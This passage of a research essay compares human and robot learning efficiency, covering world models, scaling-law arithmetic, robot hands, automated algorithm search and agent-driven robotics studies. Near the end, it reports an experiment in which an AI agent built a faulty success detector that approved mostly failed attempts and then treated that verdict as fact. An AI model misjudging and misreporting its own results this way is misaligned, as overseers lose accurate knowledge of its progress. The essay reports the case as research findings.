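5. The improved policy plays some more, and the new recordings correct the world model where its predictions were wrong.

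The program needs the real game only to learn how the game responds. Mistakes in imagined play take computing time but no real play, which matters a great deal for a robot, whose physical mistakes can break things.

DreamerV3 did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* without human examples or a planned series of lessons. Every trained copy found a diamond within 100 million steps, which is about 1,400 hours of play at the game's 20 steps a second. That is a lot of practice compared with the 20 minutes or so that an experienced player needs, though the 20 minutes doesn't count the time it took to become experienced.

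*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which never played Minecraft while learning. It was trained on 2,541 hours of play by hired people, including their keyboard and mouse actions. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long test games and found a diamond in 0.7%. An imitation policy that started from a pretrained model of images and text made the pickaxe in 11%. Practising inside its own predictions clearly helped, but experienced players find diamonds far more often.

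Their test of unlabelled video is more relevant to robots. The researchers kept all the video but removed the actions from all but 100 hours of it. On two measures of how well the world model's predictions followed the player's commands, it still achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that the full set of actions gave. If this carried over to robots, a company could train mainly on ordinary video and add a small amount of robot data. But every *Minecraft* player has the same body and controls, while a video of someone cooking shows hands that no robot has and doesn't record the force they apply.

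### Two hours of play

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the world model to search before each move as well as to practise. The program takes several possible actions, some favoured by its policy and some from a wider spread, and predicts where each one leads. It repeatedly drops the weaker half and uses the remaining computation on the others. It then trains the policy to make the choice the search selected, so the next search starts from a better guess. It also revisits old recordings and works out what it would do now, so it learns more from the same play.

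The researchers tested the program on Atari 100k, a set of 26 old video games with a limit of about two hours of play on each. In the table below, 0% is random play and 100% is the standard human score.

| Game | What the player does | Human score | EfficientZero V2 | Share of human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | Bounces a ball to knock out bricks | 30.5 | 400.1 | 1,383% |
| *Asterix* | Catches some objects and avoids others | 8,503 | 61,810 | 743% |
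| *Pong* | Plays table tennis | 14.6 | 20.8 | 118% |
| *Alien* | Clears a maze while creatures give chase | 7,128 | 1,558 | 19% |
| *Seaquest* | Rescues divers and surfaces for air | 42,055 | 1,974 | 5% |
| *Private Eye* | Searches a town for clues | 69,571 | 100 | 0.1% |
| *Freeway* | Crosses a busy road | 29.6 | 0 | 0% |

The average over all 26 games is 243% of the human level, but a few very high scores raise the average, and the median is 129%. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports an average of 157% and a median of 71% for a newer program. On nine games, the human score is higher than the scores of all nine learning programs that Wang and colleagues list.

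According to *DyMoDreamer*, the human players had the same limit on practice in each game as the machine, which makes the comparison unusually fair to the machine. In *Breakout* the machine wins easily, even though it started with random parameters and the person had a lifetime of experience. Fast, exact reactions explain some of this, but the result still makes it hard to maintain that people always learn more from each hour of practice than known algorithms do.

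Humans have the advantage in games where rewards are rare or the player must carry out a long plan. In *Freeway*, a player scores only after crossing the whole road. A person sees the road and tries to cross it, but a program that presses keys at random will almost never get across, so it may not learn within two hours that crossing earns points.

Prior knowledge explains part of the gap, but another part may come from robots' inability to plan over long periods. An agent that imagines sixteen steps ahead covers about one second of Atari play, and its critic has to estimate everything after that. A person can think "find the clue, then go back to the station" without imagining each footstep. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* calls this temporal abstraction, and believes that people use it constantly but few systems that learn from a world model can do it.

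Another commenter cited a program that learned simple Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people do. Its designers had written in general human assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals. This suggests that priors matter more than the learning rule, and it gives some support to the code reading of the argument. But the games were much simpler than a kitchen, and nobody has written down a comparable list of assumptions for handling cloth.

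### Whether imagined practice counts

By Byrnes's reasoning about AlphaZero and its 40 million games, any comparison between DreamerV3 and a person should count the program's imagined play as well as its real play. If the program replays each recorded moment ten times and imagines 16 steps from it each time, two hours of real play produce 320 hours of imagined play.

Brains may also rehearse a great deal. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* refers to hippocampal replay, in which brain cells repeat sequences of activity from recent experience. A commenter suggested that much of this could be unconscious and run many times faster than real life, which Byrnes finds implausible. If Byrnes is right, people learn much more than Dreamer from each real or imagined step, and the brain has an algorithm that engineers lack. If the commenter is right, the brain and Dreamer are doing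 something similar, and the brain rehearses more than we notice. Nobody has measured how much a person learns from replay, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them is right.

The disagreement matters less for robots, because a method that turned one hour of robot time into 160 hours of useful practice would reduce the shortage of robot data whether or not brains work that way. Such a method is limited by the accuracy of its world model, which has to learn about friction and contact from real recordings of them. Driving also suggests that simulated practice is not enough by itself. Waymo and Tesla both train their policies inside learned simulators, and they still rely on far more driving than any person has done.

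### How much a better learning rule might add

One reading of the argument is that robots need a better learning rule, meaning a better procedure for adjusting their networks. Like Meister, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* questions whether the brain has one. The usual rule, backpropagation, traces an error back through the network, and the brain has no obvious way to do this. The rules that researchers have proposed for real neurons do worse on large tasks. Engineers have also searched hard for better rules, yet Adam, the most common one, is still widely used more than a decade after its introduction, although newer rules such as Muon bring real improvements.

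Other changes to training have saved more data. The essay describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on artificial patterns before training it on text. Each pattern was a grid of cells that changed according to a hidden rule, which the model had to infer from the pattern so far. About 160 million tokens of these patterns helped later training more than 1.6 billion tokens of web text did, and training then converged 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. The essay also cites evidence that training a model on the same text four times can work almost as well as training it on four times as much new text.

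Gains like these can multiply, but each is small next to a hundred-thousand-fold gap. The artificial patterns are the most interesting case for robotics because they gave the model a useful prior without any real data. No one has yet shown the same effect for movement on a robot.

### What unlimited parameters would save

A brain may also need less data because it is bigger. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* compares the brain's 150 trillion synapses with the rumoured 10 trillion parameters of Claude Mythos, one of the largest AI models. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 15 times larger.

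The best-known formula for the effect of size comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), whose main model was called Chinchilla:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other constants come from fitting the formula to hundreds of training runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and fitted new constants to 240 of the runs.

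| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected (2024) | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

To find how much data extra parameters can save, we begin with a model that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. The amount of computing is roughly proportional to N × D, so a model with 1% more parameters must train on about 1% fewer tokens. At the best balance, the gain from the extra parameters exactly cancels the loss from the missing tokens:

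α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term, A/N^α, is therefore β/α times as large as the data term, and the two together equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now suppose that we have unlimited parameters. The size term falls to zero, and we can cut the data to a smaller amount, D′, until the data term has grown to fill the gap:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Solving for the saving gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original constants, this is 1.84 to the power 3.51, or about 8.5. The corrected constants give 7.1, and so does a separate fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), where α and β are both 0.353. A, B and E have dropped out, so the answer does not depend on the size of the starting model.

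Patel rounded this result to a factor of ten in his June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and concluded from it that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether". The table shows that a finite increase in size saves less.

| Parameters, compared with the best-balanced model | Data saved, original fit | Data saved, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3.7-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 100 times as many | 6.0-fold | 5.3-fold |
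| 1,000 times as many | 7.3-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Unlimited | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |

A model 15 times larger would be the size of a brain, by the count above, and would need about a quarter as much data. If people learn language from a hundred thousand times fewer words than the largest models do, the difference in size would still leave a factor of at least 12,000 unexplained.

Patel adds that other constants would not change the nature of the result. That is true of the constants researchers have measured, but not of every possible value, because the saving rises steeply as β falls. If α and β were both 0.1, unlimited parameters would cut the data about a thousandfold. A hundred-thousandfold saving would require both to be about 0.06, roughly a sixth of the measured values. So the argument depends on brains and language models having similar exponents.

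### Whether the formula applies to brains

That assumption is doubtful because the formula describes text models under one kind of training, and it is unreliable even for those when extrapolated. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted it to small training runs from the original study and used it to predict runs up to 50 times larger. Its predictions became clearly worse, although it had fitted the full set of runs well.

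A brain is much further outside the tested range. The best-balanced model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, while an eighteen-year-old who has taken in 200 million words has about one word for every 700,000 synapses. The formula fits worst when there are few tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because some of them had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar amounts of computation. Ordinary training therefore gets less out of a huge network with little data than the formula predicts. A brain that does well under these conditions would need a different way of learning, and its size would be only part of the explanation.

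However, how far outside the range the brain lies depends on what we count as data. At the corrected rate for the optic nerve, a twelve-year-old's eyes have delivered about 2.4 × 10^15 bits, or 150 trillion tokens at 16 bits each. That is about one token per synapse, which is still low, but no longer absurdly low.

Loss is also a poor measure of what people are good at. The essay notes that language models have predicted text better than people since at least 2022. Yet a child can hold a sensible conversation without being able to guess the next word of a legal contract. The formula gives the amount of data needed to reach a certain loss, which could be much more than the amount needed to reach a certain skill.

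We also don't know how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. The essay cites a study that needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate one detailed model of a cortical neuron, which suggests that neurons do more than a simple count implies. Byrnes objects that much of this detail may have no function, just as an accurate model of a transistor has 22 parameters even though a computer uses the transistor only as a switch.

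The case for brain size rests on more than the formula. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that AI companies have had more text than they could afford to train on, so they have built fairly small models and trained them on a great deal of data. An animal's lifespan, by contrast, limits its experience, while extra synapses require only energy. On this account, evolution produced a huge, sparsely connected network with a learning procedure adapted to scarce data. Byrnes concedes that this story "hangs together", but rejects it. He points to differences unrelated to size, such as people's ability to keep learning throughout life, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. He even guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a system with human-level intelligence from scratch, which could not be true if such intelligence required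 a network as large as the brain.

Experiments with game-playing programs give some support to both sides. DreamerV3 scored higher and needed less play as it grew from 12 million to 400 million parameters. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained world models of different sizes on the same two hours of recorded play for each Atari game. Bigger models predicted better in some games and worse in others. When Kim trained each model on all 26 games, bigger models did better in every game once they passed a certain size. Policies trained only inside the combined model reached a median of 77% of the level of an expert program that had trained on hundreds of millions of steps. The recordings came from that expert's play, so the model did not have to discover good play.

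Kim's result suggests that a large network needs varied experience before its size helps. If that is also true of brains, size and childhood are not separate explanations of fast learning. In that case, a robot company that trained a brain-sized network on one warehouse task should not expect it to learn like a person.

### Small computers in cars

In driving, the size argument is that a car must carry its own computer, which limits the size of its network. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory. At four bits per parameter, that holds at most 32 billion parameters, with no room left for the rest of the driving software. A brain has more than 4,000 times as many synapses. Companies can run much larger models in their data centres, for example to simulate traffic, but the policy that steers has to fit in the car.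 On this view, the billions of miles make up for a network that is too small.

The Chinchilla formula partly supports this. It predicts that a small model with unlimited training data can match the loss of a larger model that has the best balance of size and data, but only if the larger model is at most about ten times its size (seven times with the corrected constants). If driving followed the same pattern, a small onboard policy could improve only up to a limit, however many miles it trained on.

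But the formula comes from text, and driving may need much less of the brain than language does. Artificial vision networks also reuse feature detectors across the whole image, whereas the visual cortex has to repeat them, though according to the essay this probably changes the comparison only slightly. Waymo's cars, with computers that fit in a car, already have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, so any ceiling must be higher than the average human driver on that measure.

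The argument also does not counter Byrnes's thought experiment about a virtual childhood. A company could run that test with the network in a data centre and the car in a simulator, so the size of the car's computer would not matter.

### Hands and touch

Human hands are much better than robot hands. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* cites figures from the engineering newsletter Construction Physics. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors and can tell apart textures that differ by a few nanometres. One robot hand has 17 touch sensors and another, from Unitree, has 94. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, compared with 9 kilograms for the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 and 4 kilograms for the Shadow hand, one of the most advanced five-fingered designs.

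More sensors help with the task at hand and also make practice more informative. A person who picks up a glass feels it start to slip, tightens the grip and learns from the correction within a fraction of a second. A robot with a camera and no touch sensors may learn only that the glass fell. An hour of the person's practice therefore contains information that no algorithm could extract from an hour of the robot's.

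Muscles may also make control easier than motors do. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, built a flexible arm driven by artificial muscles and trained its controller in simulation. Without further training, the real arm reached its targets to within 5 millimetres on average. It stayed that accurate when up to three muscles failed, because the others compensated. Three separately controlled channels are enough to reach any point, but accuracy improved with 6 and again with 12. Extra muscles thus made the problem easier, although reaching through empty air avoids the hard part of handling objects.

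Simulated evolution led to a similar conclusion, since bodies that evolved on difficult ground were easier to learn to control. But better hardware takes time to build and test. Inference Magazine describes projects funded by ARIA, a British research agency, to develop electronic skin, artificial muscles and motors that need fewer gears. It expects AI to help design such parts, but argues that somebody still has to make the materials and test them until they wear out.

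### The same arms with a person in control

Teleoperation is a way to find out how much of the gap comes from the body, because a person steering a robot arm has to work with its weak grip and clumsy fingers.

In a comment on Inference Magazine's essay, Byrnes agrees with Patel that learning to operate a robot remotely takes "hours not years of practice". He also remembers a video, probably more than ten years old, in which a remotely controlled robot folded sheets and cleared a table in a messy house. Neither cites a study that timed new operators or counted their failures, so their estimate is an informed impression. The rotated-cursor experiments make it believable, and the block-picking experiment that Peng describes showed that operators can work from the robot's own camera view.

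The recordings that companies collect are also evidence, because each successful one shows that a person managed the task with that robot. But companies usually discard the failures, and the recordings they keep come from people who have already practised. A large dataset therefore shows only what a good operator can do after an unknown amount of training. A laboratory could easily measure the effect of practice by giving twenty beginners the same robot arm, recording every attempt from the first minute, and plotting their success rate on ten household tasks against hours of practice. It could then train a policy on the same number of hours with the same arm and cameras.

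That experiment would show which failures come from the hardware. If the operators failed at the same tasks as the policy, the hands would be a likely cause. Fitting a puzzle piece into its slot would be a good first task because it depends so much on touch.

But the experiment would not separate the learning algorithm from the prior, because the operator brings both to the controls. When an operator sees a plate tilt and tightens the gripper, the skill could come from a brain that learns quickly or from decades of handling plates, cups, cloth and cutlery, and the policy may lack either one.

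A person operating a robot works with the robot's body, but learned about slipping and squeezing with human hands, which have 17,000 touch receptors each. The operator can apply that knowledge with a gripper that may have no touch receptors, while a policy trained only on the gripper's recordings never had such hands to learn with. Poor hardware could therefore be part of the reason that robots learn slowly, even for tasks that an operator can do perfectly well with the same hardware.

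Scrambling the controls, so that each lever moved an arbitrary mixture of joints, would weaken the operator's prior. The operator would still know how plates behave but would have to learn the controls from scratch, as a program with random parameters would. If people learned the scrambled controls far faster than any known algorithm, that would be good evidence for a better learning rule. The closest existing result suggests otherwise, since people learned to shoot at targets at a speed within the range of existing algorithms.

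Among the explanations that software could copy, long-range planning and exploration look the most promising, because the games in which people still clearly outperform programs with the same amount of practice are the ones that require these skills. A better learning rule has the least direct evidence.

| Candidate | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained | Could software copy it without new robot data? |
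|---|---|---|---|
| A better rule for adjusting connections | Little so far | Why people are no faster than known rules at simple aiming | Yes, if such a rule exists |
| Practice inside a world model | How a program can match people after two hours of play | Driving, where companies already use it | The method, yes, but the model needs recordings of real contact |
| Long-range planning and exploration | People's lead in slow games with rare rewards | How much of that lead is knowledge of the world | Probably, though it needs a good world model |
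| More parameters | A saving of about four times at brain size, and at most 8.5 times, if the language-model formula applies | Most of the gap in language | Yes in a data centre, but not in a car or a small robot |
| Inherited priors, including reward functions | Walking soon after birth, and perhaps some dexterity | Fast learning of recent skills such as mathematics | In part, if designers or a search in simulation can find them |
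| Priors from lifetime experience | Much of an adult's speed on a new task | People's remaining lead when a game hides its familiar cues | Only by learning from other data, such as video and text |
| Better hands and touch | Tasks that human operators also fail with the same robot | Tasks that operators manage and policies do not | No |

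## Could automated search find the missing algorithm?

If part of the gap between people and robots comes from a missing algorithm, Forethought expects AI systems to find it quickly. Its September 2026 essay makes the most developed case that automated algorithm search, in which AI systems propose, run and select new learning algorithms with little human help, could end the shortage of robot data.

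### From the data centre to the workplace

The argument has five steps.

1. AI systems become as good at AI research as people. Forethought calls this point parity, and places it where an AI company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers.
2. Research then accelerates, because each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one on roughly the same stock of chips. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion and expects it to fit many years of progress into one.
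3. The automated researchers develop a learning algorithm that needs as little experience as a person does, or less. Human learning proves that such an algorithm is possible.
4. They develop it mainly on digital tasks, but it also works on physical ones, because learning algorithms transfer between domains even though trained networks do not.
5. People record the real-world experience that the new algorithm needs. This takes only months, because it needs so little.

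In competitive industries, Forethought guesses, AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

The essay does not assume that AI systems learn efficiently at the start. They could reach parity with people through speed and numbers while still learning far less efficiently. The explosion itself therefore has to produce better sample efficiency. Forethought sees four routes to it: better training algorithms, learning within a model's working memory, practice data that AI systems generate, and entirely new approaches. Forethought is unsure whether better training algorithms alone would reach the human level, because it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far.

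This doubt weakens the link between steps 2 and 3. Forecasts of an explosion extend a trend in which the same capability takes less and less computing, and Forethought thinks better data may account for much of that trend. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes a supporting study that he paid for. It compared public training datasets and network architectures from 2019 to 2026, and the data explained more of the progress in pretraining. Most of the gain came from better filtering and synthetic data. Patel finds this encouraging because machine-learning researchers did the work without expertise in other fields, and automated researchers could do the same. The result is less encouraging for robots, because filtering only helps when there is already a large stock of data to filter.

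### A thousand people for four months

Step 5 depends on an estimate by Forethought, which imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months, giving AI 300 years of experience. The estimate is right if a year means a year in a job, since 1,000 people working for four months adds up to 333 years. At 40 hours a week, each person would record about 690 hours and the group about 690,000, or 79 years of continuous recording. That is still about two and a half times the data behind GEN-0, for a single job.

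The plan could also work with a mediocre algorithm. If an apprentice learns a trade in three years, the recordings would contain about a hundred times as much time on the job. An algorithm that learned only a hundredth as much from each hour as the apprentice does would still have enough data to learn the trade.

But head-camera footage, like any other video of people at work, doesn't record forces. This matters little for office work, because a screen recording captures most of what the worker does. For plumbing or nursing, collecting force data would take sensors on the workers' hands or a thousand remote-controlled robots. The calculation is therefore sound for the number of hours, but it doesn't account for their quality, which is where robot data is weakest.

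Companies may also refuse to share recordings of skills that set them apart from competitors. Forethought answers that an AI company could pay the owner more than the skills would earn it, or train a separate copy that only the owner may use. It accepts that separate copies would learn more slowly than one system trained on everyone's data.

### The direction of transfer

Step 4 rests on three examples. AlphaZero's learning algorithm worked for both chess and Go, although a network trained on one game cannot play the other. The Transformer architecture, developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, yet people also use it to learn string theory.

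Evolution tested every brain in a body for hundreds of millions of years before anyone did algebra, so the human example shows that a learner selected for physical life can cope with abstract work. Automated researchers would need the reverse, because they would select a learner on code, games and mathematics and then use it to control a body. A learner could do well on those tasks even if it handled delay badly or failed to notice that a cup was slipping, so the search could discard whatever helps with such things.

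The Transformer is the better example, because it moved from text to robots. It let robots learn from large mixtures of recordings, but not from small amounts of data. π0, which is built on this architecture, still needed thousands of hours of recordings. The example therefore doesn't show whether an advantage in sample efficiency would also carry over from text to robots.

The Occam bound gives one reason why a search that makes an algorithm learn code faster might not make it learn physical tasks faster. A learner needs fewer examples for rules it considers probable in advance, but the probabilities of all rules share a fixed total. The search works partly by raising the probability of rules that are common in code, which lowers the probability of other rules. If it lowers only the probability of rules that hold nowhere, the algorithm improves in every domain. If it also lowers the probability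 of rules about cloth and friction, the algorithm will need more data to learn laundry than before.

As a safeguard, Forethought proposes that researchers develop an algorithm on one set of digital tasks, then test it on very different ones, such as an online game or a government computer system, along with a few real-world tasks. They would repeat this until an algorithm transferred well. Evolution, by contrast, never selected learners for their ability to do mathematics. The real-world tasks matter most here because even varied digital tasks all run on a computer that responds exactly and can be restarted as often as needed. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm would work in the physical world, which lacks both properties.

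### A learning rule found by machine

The best evidence that automated search can find a general learning algorithm comes from DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind system that discovers rules for reinforcement learning (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). Researchers normally write such a rule as an equation, but DiscoRL's rule is a neural network, called the meta-network.

1. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so at first its lessons are useless.
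2. A large population of agents plays, each in its own game. As well as choosing actions, each agent outputs extra predictions whose meaning nobody has fixed in advance.
3. The meta-network takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for what the agent should do and predict. Training moves the agent towards those targets.
4. The system measures how well the agents now play, calculates how small changes to the meta-network would have made them play better, and makes those changes. Then it repeats the process.

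The researchers finally freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents on games that were not part of the search. They found a first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, and tested it on two unfamiliar collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the search to find Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which differ greatly from the training games in what the agent observes and can do. On several of these benchmarks, DiscoRL beat the best existing algorithms or came close to them. The rules improved as the researchers added more games and more variety. Five years earlier, Oh, Hessel and colleagues had used only toy environments to find a rule that scored reasonably well on Atari (*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2020). So learning rules do transfer between quite different digital tasks, as step 4 requires.

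However, the DiscoRL search did not look for human-like sample efficiency. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) notes that DiscoRL's agents each trained for between 20 million and 200 million steps. Even 20 million steps is nearly four days of continuous play at Atari's normal speed. A search that scores rules after that much play will favour rules that make good use of plentiful experience, and a rule that learned a game in two hours but then stopped improving would lose.

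The search also required a lot of experience, about 34 billion steps for Disco57 by Gaspard's estimate. At normal speed that is 18 to 72 years of play, depending on whether a step covers one frame or four. A simulator can generate this quickly, and Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores. Physical robots would need roughly 160,000 to 630,000 hours, about the size of the largest robot datasets, and someone or something would have to reset the scene after every attempt.

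Gaspard, an independent researcher, tested how well a learning rule found in artificial games would work on other games. He applied DiscoRL's method to 16 games whose physics and rewards came from random neural networks. He then compared the resulting rule with its untrained starting point, with Disco103 and with DQN, a standard algorithm from 2015. On four artificial games that the search had not used, the new rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN's score. The table shows average scores over five agents after 4 million steps on six games designed by people.

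| Game | Untrained rule | Rule from artificial games | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot: swing up a two-part arm | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander: land a spacecraft | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| *Breakout* | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| *Space Invaders* | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| *Q\*bert* | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| *Seaquest* | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The rule from the artificial games learned something useful for each of these, but it closed only 19% to 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN. Transfer was almost complete within one family of games but only partial outside it. This was a single search with a small budget, and a longer one might do better.

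Disco103 trailed DQN on four of the six games, including Acrobot and LunarLander, simple physics problems that are the closest in the table to controlling a robot. The conditions did not suit Disco103, so the result is a poor guide to its best performance. Gaspard's agents were small networks that received lists of numbers instead of images, and they trained for much less time than DeepMind's. But the result does suggest that a discovered rule can lose its advantage when the kind of input, the network and the amount of training all change, as they would with robots.

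### What would count as success

Forethought measures sample efficiency by how much real-world data a system needs to learn a job, so practice that the system generates for itself does not count. Patel proposes measures that do not depend on any particular method, including how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, its error in predicting unseen text, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. All of these tests can run in a data centre without a body.

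A measure for robots would have to fix the machine, the hours of real experience and the level of reliability. The hours should include failed attempts and any recordings used to adjust a simulator. The tests should use tasks and rooms that the search did not use, and the human score would come from a beginner operating the same robot by remote control. The experience used in the search itself should be reported separately because, like the experience behind evolution, it is gathered once and serves every later task if the algorithm transfers.

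An algorithm could fail this test and still be very valuable. If it cut the data for π0's hardest tasks from 100 hours to 10, the robot would still need more time than a person, who probably needs about five hours to learn such a task through robot arms. But a company could teach the robot ten times as many of these tasks with the same amount of data.

### What the search would have to find

How well automated search could work depends on what robots are missing. If each round of a search tries n candidates and keeps the best one, that choice supplies at most log₂ n bits of information about what works, or about ten bits for 1,000 candidates. The table is based on assumed round times of a minute in a data centre and a day with a thousand robots.

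| Missing information | Rounds needed | Time in a data centre | Time on robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 100 | Under two hours | 100 days |
| 1 million bits | 100,000 | 70 days | 275 years |

Real searches can do much better than this, because a trial can provide more information than which candidate won. DiscoRL calculates which way to change every parameter, and an AI agent can read a log and see why the gripper missed. Researchers also begin with everything in the published literature. But noise in the tests often makes the wrong candidate win. The figures are useful only for comparing the rows.

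If robots lack a compact learning rule, the missing information is small and isn't specific to bodies, so a digital search might be enough to find it. Much of the testing could reuse existing robot recordings, though a recording can't show what would have happened if the policy had moved differently. Of the possible explanations, this one is the most favorable to automated search but has the least direct support. DiscoRL shows that machines can find rules of this sort.

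If robots instead lack a compact prior about bodies and physics, like evolution may have given animals, the search needs a signal from the physical world. Tests on code and mathematics would never reward an algorithm for predicting that objects slip. A simulator can supply the signal for balance and limb movement, as it did when Gupta and colleagues evolved simulated bodies. For friction and soft materials, it may reward a wrong prior that works only in simulation. Video shows how real objects move but doesn't record force. The likely method is therefore a large search in simulation with regular checks on robots. A few minutes of real recordings can sometimes correct a simulator, so the checks might not need to be large.

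The third possibility is that robots lack bulk experience, the many particular facts about objects and places that no short rule can capture. Automated search can't find these facts in a data centre, but it may find easier ways to get them. Dreamer 4, for example, learned from video that mostly lacked recorded actions. If a new method made even 1% of YouTube's estimated 35,000 years of video usable for robots, it would provide about 3 million hours, eleven times GEN-0's dataset.

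### Agents that already improve robots

In 2026 several groups used AI agents to try to improve robots. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test on hardware. It used eight stations, each with a two-armed robot, a computer and a coding agent. The agents first built safety limits, a way to reset the scene and a program that judged success, with human feedback. People also supplied a few minutes of successful and failed examples for each task. The agents then worked alone, reading papers, changing the training code, running the robot and keeping what helped.

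The resulting policies reached 99% success within eight tries on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into position, putting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie. A robot that succeeded on 44% of tries would reach the same figure if its tries were independent. These were not, because the policy could react to its previous failure. Xiao and colleagues regard such recovery as part of the skill.

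Their comparison of simulation with reality is directly relevant to step 4. All three coding agents they tested solved the T-block task in simulation, but two failed on real robots, which the researchers attribute to friction, robot dynamics and object movements that vary from trial to trial. Adding robots sped up the work, but less than proportionally. Going from one robot and one agent to eight of each cut the time for the T-block from about five hours to two, and for the pins from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The agents spent more of their time reading each other's work, each robot stood idle for longer, and computing use rose faster than the number of robots.

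Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, tested seven language models as robot researchers on 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones. In one mode, which they used only in simulation, the agent trained another model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote programs that did the tasks, then trained π0.5 on the successful attempts, deciding for itself which data to use and how to train. On two families of household tasks, the trained policy came within two percentage points of the programs. On two others, it fell short by 21 and 36 points.

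The researchers attribute the difference to the number of demonstrations. In the hardest family, tasks with fewer than 50 successful demonstrations ended at 20.8%, and those with 300 or more ended at 94.0%. The simulator for that family was slow and produced about a seventh as many episodes per hour of the agent's time. Harder tasks also yield fewer successes, so the number of demonstrations cannot explain the whole gap. Still, an automated researcher that was free to change the training method ran short of data even in simulation, where data is easiest to collect.

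The agents also performed worse as the tests became less like their practice. Wang and colleagues report these average success rates for Opus 5 in simulation.

| Test | Programs the agent wrote | Policy the agent trained |
|---|---|---|
| New starting positions in practised tasks | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| Same tasks with changed scenes or faulty hardware | 59.7% | 55.3% |
| New tasks in the same simulator | 33.3% | 43.1% |
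| New tasks in a different simulator | 28.7% | 10.2% |

This fits Forethought's claim that trained skills transfer badly while learning algorithms transfer well. The experiment shows only that trained skills transfer badly, because the agents kept the same learning methods throughout. But general routines for gripping and moving carried over to the new simulator, and one model did much better with routines that another model had saved.

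The study also shows how a search goes wrong when its measure of success is faulty. In one run, Opus 5 had to judge its own practice and built a success detector from sixteen attempts. The detector then approved 699 attempts, 91% of which had failed. The agent saved the verdict as a fact and stopped trying to improve those grasps. That run scored 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same setup. On the physical robots, six practice runs reached ten successes in a row, but only one then succeeded in all ten scenes that an operator arranged, and two succeeded in only four each. The agents had been resetting the scenes themselves during practice and had rarely created difficult starting positions.

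Other projects put agents in charge of more of the research without changing the learning rule. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes an agent that ran fourteen waves of experiments on a four-legged robot's walking policy, following a direction set by a person. The best policy completed 97% of its episodes, and two further waves failed to beat it. The paper mainly reports the metrics researchers normally use for training in simulation, and it presents the research process, not a new algorithm, as its contribution. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), the agent likewise decides what to try next and compares the results, while existing training methods do the learning.

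| Project | What the agents changed | Role of people | Check on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoRL | The learning rule itself | Designed the search and chose the games | No, games only |
| ENPIRE | Training code, settings, control programs | Helped set up each task | Yes, with eight tries allowed |
| SEAR, training a policy | Data selection and training recipe | Set the tasks and budgets | No |
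| SEAR, writing programs | Control programs and saved routines | Staged the final tests | Yes, five tasks |
| Walking study | Rewards, settings and code for one robot | Set the direction | None among the headline results |

Automated search has found a general learning rule in games and has improved policies on real robots, but no project in the table has done both. The missing experiment would train a robot with a learning rule found by automated search and compare how much real-world experience it needs with how much it needs under the best human-written rule.

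### How hard the search could be

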